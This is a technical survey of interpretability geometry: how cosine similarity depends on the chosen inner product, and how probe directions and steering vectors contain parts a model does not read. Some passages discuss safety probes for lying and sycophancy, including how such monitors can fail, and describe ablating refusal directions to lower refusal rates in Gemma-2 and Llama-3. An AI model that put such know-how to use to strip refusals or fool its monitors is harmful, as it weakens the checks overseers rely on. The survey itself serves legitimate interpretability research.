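$$\cos_G(u,v) = \frac{u^\top G v}{\lVert u\rVert_G\,\lVert v\rVert_G}, \qquad \text{where } \lVert u\rVert_G = \sqrt{u^\top G u}.$$

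Cain (2026) argues in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that a network's behaviour often gives no reason to prefer one $G$ over another. If a layer computes $Wh$, we can replace $h$ with $Dh$ and $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $D$, without changing the output. But the ordinary cosine in the new coordinates equals $\cos_G$ in the old ones, with $G = D^\top D$. Physicists use the term gauge freedom when different descriptions give the same behaviour.

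For example, a reader with the single row $(1, 0)$ outputs 1 for both $u = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$, whose cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the second coordinate of each vector by 3 gives $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, whose cosine similarity is −0.8. Dividing it by 3 instead gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. The reader still outputs 1 for each vector in both cases.

The null share also changes, from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, because a vector's null-space component comes from an orthogonal projection, and orthogonality depends on the inner product. Whether a vector lies in the null space doesn't depend on the coordinates, since $Wv = 0$ still holds after the change.

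Cain demonstrated the effect on a small network trained to recognise digits. Changing the coordinates of a hidden layer, and adjusting the final classifier to match, left every prediction the same but altered the cosines between hidden states by 0.13 on average. A typical hidden state lost one or two of its ten nearest neighbours. In a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.05. Neither network was a transformer. These figures depend on the $D$ the experimenter chose, so they illustrate the algebra but don't measure how misleading cosines are in practice.

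A transformer's residual stream allows fewer changes of coordinates that preserve the model's output. Stretching some coordinates more than others changes the length that the normalisation divides by, and adjusting the weight matrices cannot generally undo that. Rotating the residual stream of an RMSNorm model preserves the output if we fold the normalisation's learned weights into the matrices and rotate those to match, but rotation also leaves cosine similarities unchanged.

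Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask researchers to state which group of coordinate changes they regard as only redescribing the model, and to report only quantities that all of those changes preserve. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve the cosine between two differences of means, but general invertible maps do not. Inside an attention head, we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible $\Lambda$ and the key matrix by $\Lambda^{-\top}$, the inverse transpose, without changing the attention scores. Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed inner product on query vectors is preserved by all such changes, so an angle between two query vectors is a property of the particular weights and not of the function they compute. They reach the same conclusion for models with rotary position embeddings, which allow fewer of these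 changes. The changes do not affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to reject cosines there.

They also point out that the cosine between a probe direction and a steering vector depends on the coordinates used for the activations. If the activations change from $h$ to $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe direction $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Their dot product $w^\top v$, which is the amount by which adding $v$ raises the probe's score, stays the same. Their cosine generally changes, because computing it treats the two as vectors of the same kind, which requires an inner product.

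A cosine similarity in the residual stream must stay the same under a change of coordinates to be meaningful, but that isn't enough. Even if it reflects a real property of the model, it may come mostly from directions that have no effect on the reader being studied.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposed choosing an inner product according to meaning. It analyzes the end of the model, where each token $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$ and its logit is the dot product of $\gamma(y)$ with the final state. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it doesn't determine which inner product to use.

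"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" adds the principle that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. A word's language and its gender are independent, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not independent, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is one that makes all independent concepts perpendicular.

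To find one, Park and colleagues assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of independent concepts are statistically independent. This leads to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. They acknowledge having no principle for setting these numbers and choose the simplest member:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, a linear change that gives them equal variance in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

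They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, estimating each concept's direction from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. Multiplying a concept's direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ turns it into a steering vector for the final state. With the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

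The causal inner product gives near-null directions almost no weight when it compares steering vectors, but the most weight when it compares vectors built from the unembedding itself, such as the one for "queen" minus "king". For steering vectors $u$ and $v$ added to the final state, the inner product is $u^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,v$. Adding $u$ changes the logit of token $y$ by $u^\top\gamma(y)$, so this product is the covariance of the two vectors' logit changes across the vocabulary, and the cosine is their correlation. A direction that the unembedding almost ignores barely changes the logits, so it adds little to this covariance. For vectors built from the unembedding, the inner product uses the inverse covariance, which is largest along those same directions.

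Golechha and Nandi (2024) argued that finding independent concepts perpendicular shows little, because even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, according to the summary in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a fuller version of the criticism, adds that whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors towards being perpendicular whatever they mean. If the space had as many dimensions as there are tokens, the vectors could become exactly perpendicular, and any invented system of categories would then show the predicted geometry.

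Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the critics ran tests using code from a later extension of the framework to nested categories, such as mammals within animals. In Gemma-2B, the directions for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The patterns found for real categories also appeared with categories of random words and with an untrained, random unembedding.

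The criticism is a strong objection to using near-zero cosines as evidence. The overlaps between related concepts are harder to dismiss, because independent random directions wouldn't produce them. But some concepts share words. The directions from English to French and from French to German both depend on the vectors for French words, so they would overlap even if every word's vector were perpendicular to every other. The steering result also follows partly from the method, since adding the steering vector changes each token's logit by exactly that token's causal inner product with the concept direction.

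Park and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both note that the theory covers only the final state. Most probes and steering vectors, however, come from intermediate layers.

### Weighting the cosine by the output

A more direct correction is to compare what the two vectors do to a reader's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use the cosine

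$$\cos_M(u,v) = \frac{(Ju)^\top (Jv)}{\lVert Ju\rVert\,\lVert Jv\rVert}, \qquad M = J^\top J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the output of interest. For a linear reader, $J$ is just its matrix. Null-space components disappear, because $J$ maps them to zero. Two vectors with identical row-space parts get an output-weighted cosine of 1, and two with opposite row-space parts get −1. If a vector is entirely null, the cosine is undefined.

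Even after the null space is projected out, the ordinary cosine of what remains can differ greatly from the similarity of the outputs. Suppose the reader multiplies one row-space coordinate by 10 and another by 1. The row-space parts $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but their outputs, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, have a cosine of 0.98. The output-weighted cosine accounts for this by weighting each singular direction by the square of its singular value. It also requires no cutoff for the effective null space, which is useful when the singular values decline smoothly.

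The output-weighted cosine doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the activation space, because the change in $J$ cancels the change in the vectors. But it still requires an inner product on the outputs. With raw logits, we should first subtract the average logit change, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. At the final state, with the unembedding as $J$, this gives the same correlation of logit changes as the causal inner product does for steering vectors.

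An unweighted comparison of logit changes counts implausible tokens as much as the leading candidates. Weighting tokens by their predicted probability better reflects the effect on the prediction. For small changes, the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions is approximately half the variance of the logit changes under those probabilities.

### When the Jacobian varies

These probabilities differ between inputs, and so does the Jacobian of any nonlinear function. One way to handle this is to average over inputs, which for vectors added at the same strength everywhere means replacing $M$ with the average of $J(x)^\top J(x)$.

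The average can hide differences between inputs. Take $u = (1, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$ again, and suppose the Jacobian is $(1, 0)$ on half of the inputs and $(0, 1)$ on the other half. The two vectors have identical effects on the first half and opposite effects on the second, but the averaged cosine is 0, as if the effects were unrelated. Inputs with large Jacobians also get more weight, so a few sensitive prompts can determine the result. Reporting the spread of the cosine across inputs would reveal both problems.

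Steering often uses large steps, which creates a separate difficulty. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the cosine similarity of the true output changes and the Jacobian's prediction of it. The bound depends on the size of the second derivatives along the whole path from the original activation to the changed one. For short steps, the gap shrinks in proportion to step size.

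Derivatives at the starting activation don't show whether the output stays linear over a large steering step. For example, suppose the output is $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ and the activation starts at 0. The first derivative there is 1 and the second is 0, so the function looks linear. But a step of −1 changes the output by $-1 - K$ instead of −1, and $K$ can be as large as we like. For strong steering, it is safer to run the model with each vector added, record the changes in the output, and take the cosine similarity of those changes.

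### Decoder cosines and effects

Suvorikova and colleagues developed these measures for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a fixed decoder vector and a strength that varies with the input. Researchers commonly match latents from different SAEs by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors.

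The paper proves that the cosine similarity between two decoder vectors can be a very poor measure of how similar their effects are. In one construction, two perpendicular decoder vectors have identical effects because the Jacobian responds only to the direction of their sum. Half of each vector's squared norm lies in the null space. The vectors have identical row-space parts and opposite null-space parts, so the contributions of these parts to the cosine cancel.

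In another construction, the decoder vectors are nearly parallel but have opposite effects. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, with $Jp = 0$ and $Jq \neq 0$, and let the decoder vectors point along $p + \epsilon q$ and $p - \epsilon q$. Their cosine is $(1-\epsilon^2)/(1+\epsilon^2)$, which approaches 1 as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but their output-weighted cosine is always −1. Setting $\epsilon = 1/3$ gives the earlier case with a null share of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.8.

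The similarity of two latents' effects also depends on when the latents are active. If the Jacobian is constant, the paper's first-order measure of effect similarity equals the output-weighted cosine multiplied by a measure of co-activation. The co-activation measure is 1 when the latents' activation strengths are always proportional and 0 when the latents are never active together. Two latents with the same decoder vector therefore have an effect similarity of zero if they are never active on the same input.

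Both constructions show that this can happen, but not how often it does in trained models. The paper's experiments compare decoder vectors with activation patterns and do not measure effects on the output. In one experiment, five SAEs with 64 latents each were trained on the same layer of the tiny model TinyStories-1M, differing only in their random starting weights. About 1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while around 30% had one with an activation similarity that high. Activation similarity is somewhat inflated because activation strengths are never negative, so any two latents that are often active will score well. Still, the best one-to-one matches had an average similarity of 0.57 for activations and 0.41 for decoders, and the activation average was 0.48 when measured by ordinary correlation.

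Latents that are active on the same text can have quite different decoder vectors. Finding out whether the difference lies in directions that the model ignores would require measuring the model's outputs. Such measurements exist for steering, where vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 have produced similar behaviour.

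## Why do probe directions contain parts the model does not read?

Training a probe requires only activations and labels, so nothing in the process favours the directions that the model reads. If we record activations at one layer and then replace every later layer with random weights, the same training on those activations gives the same probe, even though the later layers are completely different. Parts of the probe direction may pick up information that the model never uses. Other parts may cancel noise in the activations, or lie along directions where the training data barely constrain the weights.

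### Information that is present but unused

A probe can work even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. Random layers still pass on some information about which words the text contains, and a probe can use it.

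Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the classic test for trained models in *Amnesic Probing*. They used the repeated projections from *Null It Out* to remove a grammatical property from the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer, until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

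| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

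A probe could detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed performance, though six data points are too few to establish much.

BERT's input included the words it was predicting in this experiment, so the task was mostly copying. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT therefore seems to use this information slightly. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may have already used it, in which case the probe detects information that later layers don't use.

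In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the direction of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features first by the dot product of their decoder vectors with the probe direction, and then by how strongly the logit difference between "True" and "False" responded to them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

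They then removed features from the activations while the model answered under an instruction to lie. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as far as removing the shared ones did.

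Some of this gap follows from the design, because the shared features were selected for their large gradients. The gap also narrowed, to 12% versus 8.5%, when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The 6% rate is well above the rate for random features, so the model does respond to some of the features that only the probe weights heavily. Still, the experiment shows that a feature can have a large weight in a probe but little effect on the model's answer.

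### Weights that cancel noise

Even a probe for a concept that the model does use can point mostly in directions the model ignores, because the best direction for classifying is often not the direction in which the classes differ. Instead of the difference of means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, linear discriminant analysis uses

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within a class. This is the optimal direction if both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. In that case, logistic regression with enough data approaches it too. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions with a lot of noise and adds weights that subtract noise shared between coordinates.

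For example, let an activation have two coordinates,

$$x_1 = s + e, \qquad x_2 = 0.2\,e,$$

where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and $e$ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The second coordinate contains no information about the class. But $x_1 - 5x_2 = s$, so the probe $(1, -5)$ is perfect. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$, and its cosine with the probe is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.20. If the model reads only $x_1$, the probe's null-space component is $(0, -5)$, which has 98% of the probe's length and 96% of its squared length.

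The weight on $x_2$ depends on the noise, not on the concept. If $x_2$ were $0.1\,e$, the perfect probe would be $(1, -10)$, even though the class signal would be unchanged. In general, the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weight vector (*Learning how to explain neural networks*, 2017). Statisticians call a coordinate like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, the term used in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025).

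In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a classifier can give a large weight to a channel that does not record the signal of interest. In one example, one electrode picks up both a brain signal and the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives them weights of equal size, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that both record the brain signal. In another example, a channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the informative one. This weight is justified because using the channel raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

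Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single probe, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of all the activations gives the pattern, up to scale. In the two-coordinate example with equally common classes, this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

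which is the direction of the difference of means.

The within-class covariance in this example has no inverse, because the noise lies exactly on a line. A common remedy is to regularise the covariance by adding a small number $\delta$ to each diagonal entry. The probe then points along $(1, -0.2/(0.04+\delta))$, and $\delta$ controls how much of the noise the probe cancels. The accuracies below assume Gaussian noise.

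| $\delta$ | Probe direction | Accuracy | Cosine with the difference of means | Null share if the model reads only $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (1, −5) | 100% | 0.20 | 96% |
| 0.04 | (1, −2.5) | 98% | 0.37 | 86% |
| 0.16 | (1, −1) | 89% | 0.71 | 50% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 84% | 1 | 0% |

If this model reads only $x_1$, then the more accurate the probe, the more of it the model does not read. But training also rewards a language model for accuracy, so one of its readers might have the probe's own weights, $(1, -5)$. The probe would then have no null-space component, and 96% of the squared length of the difference of means would be null. We cannot tell from the activations alone which case holds.

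### Weights that the data barely determine

If the training activations do not vary along a direction, the training data do not determine the probe's weight along it. Changing that weight shifts every score by the same amount, which the probe's bias term can offset. If we subtract the mean activation before training, gradient descent leaves the weight at its initial value unless we add an L2 penalty, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector and pulls this weight to zero.

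Two equally accurate probes can therefore have almost any cosine similarity. Let $w$ be a good probe of length 1 and $u$ a perpendicular unit vector along which the activations do not vary. The probes $w + cu$ and $w - cu$ classify every training example identically. Their cosine similarity is 0 when $c = 1$ and −0.6 when $c = 2$.

Real activations usually vary a little in every direction, so the data determine a weight even for directions with little variation, but with a large error. In linear regression without a penalty, the sampling error of the weight along a principal direction of the data is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the activations along it. A direction with a hundredth of the usual spread has a hundred times the usual error. That error is multiplied by an activation component a hundred times smaller, so it affects the probe's score no more than the error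 in any other direction does, but it can still account for most of the weight vector's length.

An L2 penalty shrinks a probe's weights most along directions where the activations vary little. With a penalty of strength $\delta$, the regression weight along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\delta)$ times what it would be without the penalty. If $\delta$ is 0.01, a weight along a direction with variance 1 keeps 99% of its size, and one along a direction with variance 0.0001 keeps 1%. So changing the regularisation strength can change the probe's direction a lot while barely affecting its accuracy.

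Many researchers standardise activations before fitting, which counteracts the shrinkage. Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* that converting the weights back to the original coordinates means dividing each one by that coordinate's standard deviation. If two standardised coordinates have equal weights but their original standard deviations were 1 and 0.01, the second gets a hundred times the weight of the first. In one of Jiang's networks, the resulting probe direction carried no more of the activations' variance than a random direction.

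*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports how much probes for the same concept differ. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on the same layer of Gemma-3-1B, each on a different 500 examples from the same dataset. The cosine between two probes averaged 0.25 and ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33. Gemma's residual stream has more than a thousand dimensions, so 500 activations span fewer than half of them and do not vary along the rest.

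If each probe were a common vector plus an independent error, a cosine of 0.25 between probes would mean that three quarters of each probe's squared length was error. Each probe would have a cosine of 0.5 with the common vector, and the average of all ten would have a cosine of 0.88. Averaging probes from different samples therefore removes much of this error with little computation, but it keeps any weights that cancel noise, because those recur in every sample.

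Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single minimum for each training set, so different local minima cannot be the explanation here, although Wehner and Fritz suggest they may have contributed. Random initialisation matters for probes trained without a penalty or stopped early. They varied only the examples, so their comparison does not measure the effect of initialisation or regularisation strength.

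*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), shows how badly these weights can distort comparisons. They trained probes for several kinds of truth, such as empirical facts, logic and fiction, on Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. For each pair of datasets, they compared the cosine between the two probes with how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variance in performance, while $\cos_G$, with the covariance matrix of the test data as $G$, explained 98%.

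This version of the cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success isn't surprising. If probe B works well on that data and probe A gives nearly the same scores, A must work well too. The gap between 98% and 56% is more informative because it shows how much the ordinary cosine depends on weights that barely affect the scores.

The covariance weighting discounts directions in which the data hardly vary, whether or not the model reads them. Noise-cancelling weights can also lie along high-variance directions that a downstream component does not read, and the weighting would keep those.

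### Steering and ablating along a probe direction

Detecting a concept and changing it are different claims, which Lee and colleagues list as separate versions of the linear representation hypothesis.

In the two-coordinate example, steering along the probe is inefficient. A step of length 1 along $(1, -5)$ raises $x_1$ by only 0.2 and lowers $x_2$ by 0.98, about five times the standard deviation of $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by 2, enough to turn one class into the other, lowers $x_2$ by 50 standard deviations. This is harmless if no part of the model reads $x_2$, but any component that does will receive an input far outside its normal range.

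Ying and colleagues found that a general truth direction can detect truth well but steer badly. A probe they trained on all their datasets together classified statements with 85% to 100% accuracy, depending on the dataset. In a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, steering along a direction found in the same way lowered the log odds of correct over wrong answers by 0.07 on average, while directions specific to one dataset raised them by 0.05. Both effects are small. A null-space component can weaken a steering vector of a given length but cannot reverse its effect, so the general direction must also contain something that the model reads and that lowers these odds. Ying and colleagues think the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

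Ablating a direction means removing the activation's component along it. If we ablate $(1, -5)$ in the example, the probe's score becomes zero on every input. But $x_1$ becomes $\tfrac{25}{26}s + e$, so it keeps 96% of the class signal. A reader of $x_1$ alone can classify 84% of inputs correctly before the ablation and 83% after it. Ablating the difference of means, $(1, 0)$, sets $x_1$ to zero and leaves only noise.

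A 2026 forum post, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, compared detecting, steering and ablating in real models. It computed directions for refusal and sycophancy in several model families, using both the difference of means and logistic regression. The post reports that every direction detected the behaviour with an AUC of at least 0.91. (The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) Subtracting increasing amounts of any direction steadily reduced the behaviour, but ablating the direction, which the post calls silencing, often failed.

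| Model and behaviour | Did ablating the difference of means reduce the behaviour? | Did ablating the logistic regression direction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | yes | yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | no, it rose by 3 points | yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | yes | no |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | no | not at three of four checkpoints |

In the post's table, the difference-of-means direction for Mistral has an AUC of 0.49, which is about chance, so that result is not a clean example. The two middle rows are more useful because a different method fails in each. Noise-cancelling weights could explain why logistic regression fails on sycophancy, but the post includes no test of this.

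The post attributes the unread parts of the difference of means to confounds. If the prompts that a model refuses also tend to be less formal, the difference of means combines refusal with formality. For example, if it is $(1, 3)$, with refusal as the first coordinate and formality as the second, ablating it leaves 90% of a change in the refusal coordinate alone. To correct for this, the post removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and recomputed the difference of means. In Gemma-2, ablating the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.54.

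The post proposes using the new direction when this cosine is below 0.80 and keeping the original otherwise. Of 22 test cases, 17 had a direction that silenced the behaviour, and the rule found one in all 17. But the author chose the threshold after seeing these cases, so the rule's accuracy on new models is unknown.

The post also treats ablating a direction as proof of whether the model uses it, but Jiang's results undermine that. Suppose an activation stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first copy. Ablating the probe direction leaves the second copy intact, so a model that reads the second copy will behave as before, even though it depends on $y$. Jiang tested this in 60 small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang ablated one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original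 accuracy in 58 of the networks.

Jiang then kept removing probe directions until new probes performed near chance or 100 directions had been removed. On two of the tasks, ablating a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Ablating the larger set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while ablating random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. The networks therefore depended on information that had seemed irrelevant in the first test. This dependence is less surprising because Jiang had trained them to output the quantity that the probes measured.

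Removing many directions also has problems. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* argues that probe-based methods can fail to remove a concept fully and, in the worst case, destroy every feature the task needs. A large drop in task performance after removal is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the concept. Even complete linear removal may not be enough. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that projecting a concept out of a vision model can leave information about it in the covariance of the activations, where a quadratic classifier can recover it. An MLP, which is also nonlinear, might be able to use that information.

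## How much of a steering vector does the model use?

Experiments that delete most of a steering vector show fairly clearly that the small part left can produce most of the vector's effect on one behaviour. They also show that the deleted part changes other outputs, so the model still uses it. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the boldest claim about unused parts, arguing that most of the activation space has no effect on the output. Their algebra is sound, but their experiments don't measure which parts the model leaves unused.

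### The non-identifiability argument

A quantity is identifiable if observations could, in principle, determine its value. Venkatesh and Kurapath ask whether a steering vector is identifiable from the changes it causes in a model's output. If the Jacobian at prompt $x$ gives $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then $v + \beta v_0$ has the same first-order effect on the logits as the steering vector $v$ for every number $\beta$. A single null direction therefore gives infinitely many steering vectors that point in different directions but have the same first-order effect at $x$.

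But people use one steering vector on many prompts, so $v_0$ has to be null at all of them. For prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the usable null space is the intersection

$$\ker J(x_1) \cap \ker J(x_2) \cap \dots \cap \ker J(x_N),$$

where $\ker$ stands for the null space. Adding a prompt can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise the condition and argue that the intersection stays large, because the model's weights fix the shared null directions. In their illustration, Qwen2.5-3B responds to the same 139 of its 2,048 dimensions on every prompt and ignores the same 1,909.

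That illustration assumes the point at issue. If each prompt's Jacobian responded to 139 directions unrelated to those of the other prompts, 15 prompts would leave no shared null direction, because 15 × 139 is more than 2,048. The paper's appendix gives 57 directions out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, so that model would need 72 prompts. Real Jacobians probably overlap a good deal, but measuring how much requires computing them at several prompts and stacking them.

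An exact shared null space may well be empty. Both models use RMSNorm, which guarantees no fixed null direction, and later layers can respond to whatever the unembedding nearly ignores. A large effective null space is more plausible, but then a different conclusion follows about how much data can reveal. Venkatesh and Kurapath use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a parameter. If the observed logits contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the information about the component of $v$ along a unit vector $u$ is

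$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert J(x_i)\,u\rVert^2 .$$

The sum stays at zero however many prompts we add if $u$ is null at every prompt. But if $u$ changes the logits even slightly, the sum grows with the number of prompts, and enough data will determine the component. So their conclusion that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity applies only to exactly null directions.

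The proof is also only first-order, and Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the exact nonlinear case to future work.

### The experiments

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a middle layer for five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the difference between the two sides' average activations. One formality pair was a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went.

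They then picked a random vector $v_\perp$ perpendicular to $v$, generated text with $v$ and with $v + v_\perp$, and scored how strongly each text showed the trait. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a $d$ below 0.2 is negligible. Adding $v_\perp$ mostly had small effects.

They also derived vectors for the same trait with two extraction methods. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by less than $d = 0.27$.

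If two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had identical row-space parts and equal null shares, each null share would have to be at least 77%. It could be that low only if the null-space parts pointed in exactly opposite directions. If those parts were perpendicular, the cosine could not be negative. It is hard to see why two methods of finding the same trait would produce nearly opposite null-space parts. A more mundane explanation is that the trait score missed much of what the vectors did.

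### What the experiments measured

The estimate of the null space's size comes from how activations vary over 200 prompts, so it does not involve the later layers. It would be the same if we replaced every later layer with one that read all directions equally.

The perpendicular vectors were random, so they need not lie in the null space. In the main comparison they had length 1, which may be much shorter than the steering vector $v$. If $v$ has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees. Another version of the paper, covering formality, politeness and humour, scales the addition so that $v + v_\perp$ is about as long as $v$. By Pythagoras, that also forces the addition to be small. To keep the new length within 5% of the old one, $v_\perp$ must be less than a third as long as $v$, so the cosine between the old and new vectors is at least 0.95. Two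 vectors this similar should have similar effects whether or not the model ignores the added component.

The paper's test on logits is more informative because it used perpendicular vectors as long as $v$. For formality in Qwen, adding one of these vectors moved the logits by a distance of 40.9, while steering with $v$ moved them by 43.7. A null vector would not have moved them at all, so the added vectors were far from null.

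This does not rule out a large null space. If 93% of the squared length of both $v$ and $v_\perp$ were in the null space, the two distances would still be about equal. But if none of $v$ were in the null space and 93% of the squared length of $v_\perp$ were, adding $v_\perp$ would have moved the logits only about a quarter as far as steering did. Qwen therefore seems to use about the same fraction of the formality vector as of a random vector, but this comparison doesn't show how large that fraction is.

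Venkatesh and Kurapath draw a different conclusion, from the ratio

$$R = \frac{\lVert \ell(v) - \ell(v + v_\perp)\rVert}{\lVert \ell(v) - \ell(v_{\text{rand}})\rVert},$$

where $\ell$ gives the logits under steering and $v_{\text{rand}}$ is a random vector as long as $v$. They take a ratio below 1 as evidence that perpendicular additions preserve the output. But the two distances are not comparable. The numerator measures the effect of adding one vector, while the denominator measures the effect of removing $v$ and adding another. Suppose the logits respond equally to every direction, so that there is no null space. If all the vectors have length $L$, the numerator is proportional to $L$. A random vector is almost perpendicular to $v$, so the denominator is proportional to $\sqrt{2}\,L$. The ratio is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, and the paper's ratios for Qwen are near 0.7.

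A lower ratio isn't evidence of a null space either. If $v$ moves the logits $s$ times as far as a random vector of the same length does, the same reasoning gives $R = 1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. In the three-trait version, the ratio for formality in Llama is 0.49, which corresponds to the steering vector moving the logits 1.8 times as far as a random vector.

In the same test, the most likely next token was the same under $v$ and $v + v_\perp$ in 81% to 96% of cases. To interpret this, we would need to know how often $v$ changes that token. If steering leaves it unchanged on 90% of prompts, 90% agreement between two steered models is unremarkable.

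### Does a small difference in scores show equivalence?

A trait score is a single number, so to first order it responds to only one direction in the activation space, its gradient. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.02 with that direction, so it can move the logits as far as the steering vector does and still barely change the score. According to a similar explanation in the paper's appendix, the part of a random vector that the model uses changes the logits in ways that do not push the trait consistently in one direction. This would explain the small values of $d$ even if the model had no null space, because the directions only need to be null for the score.

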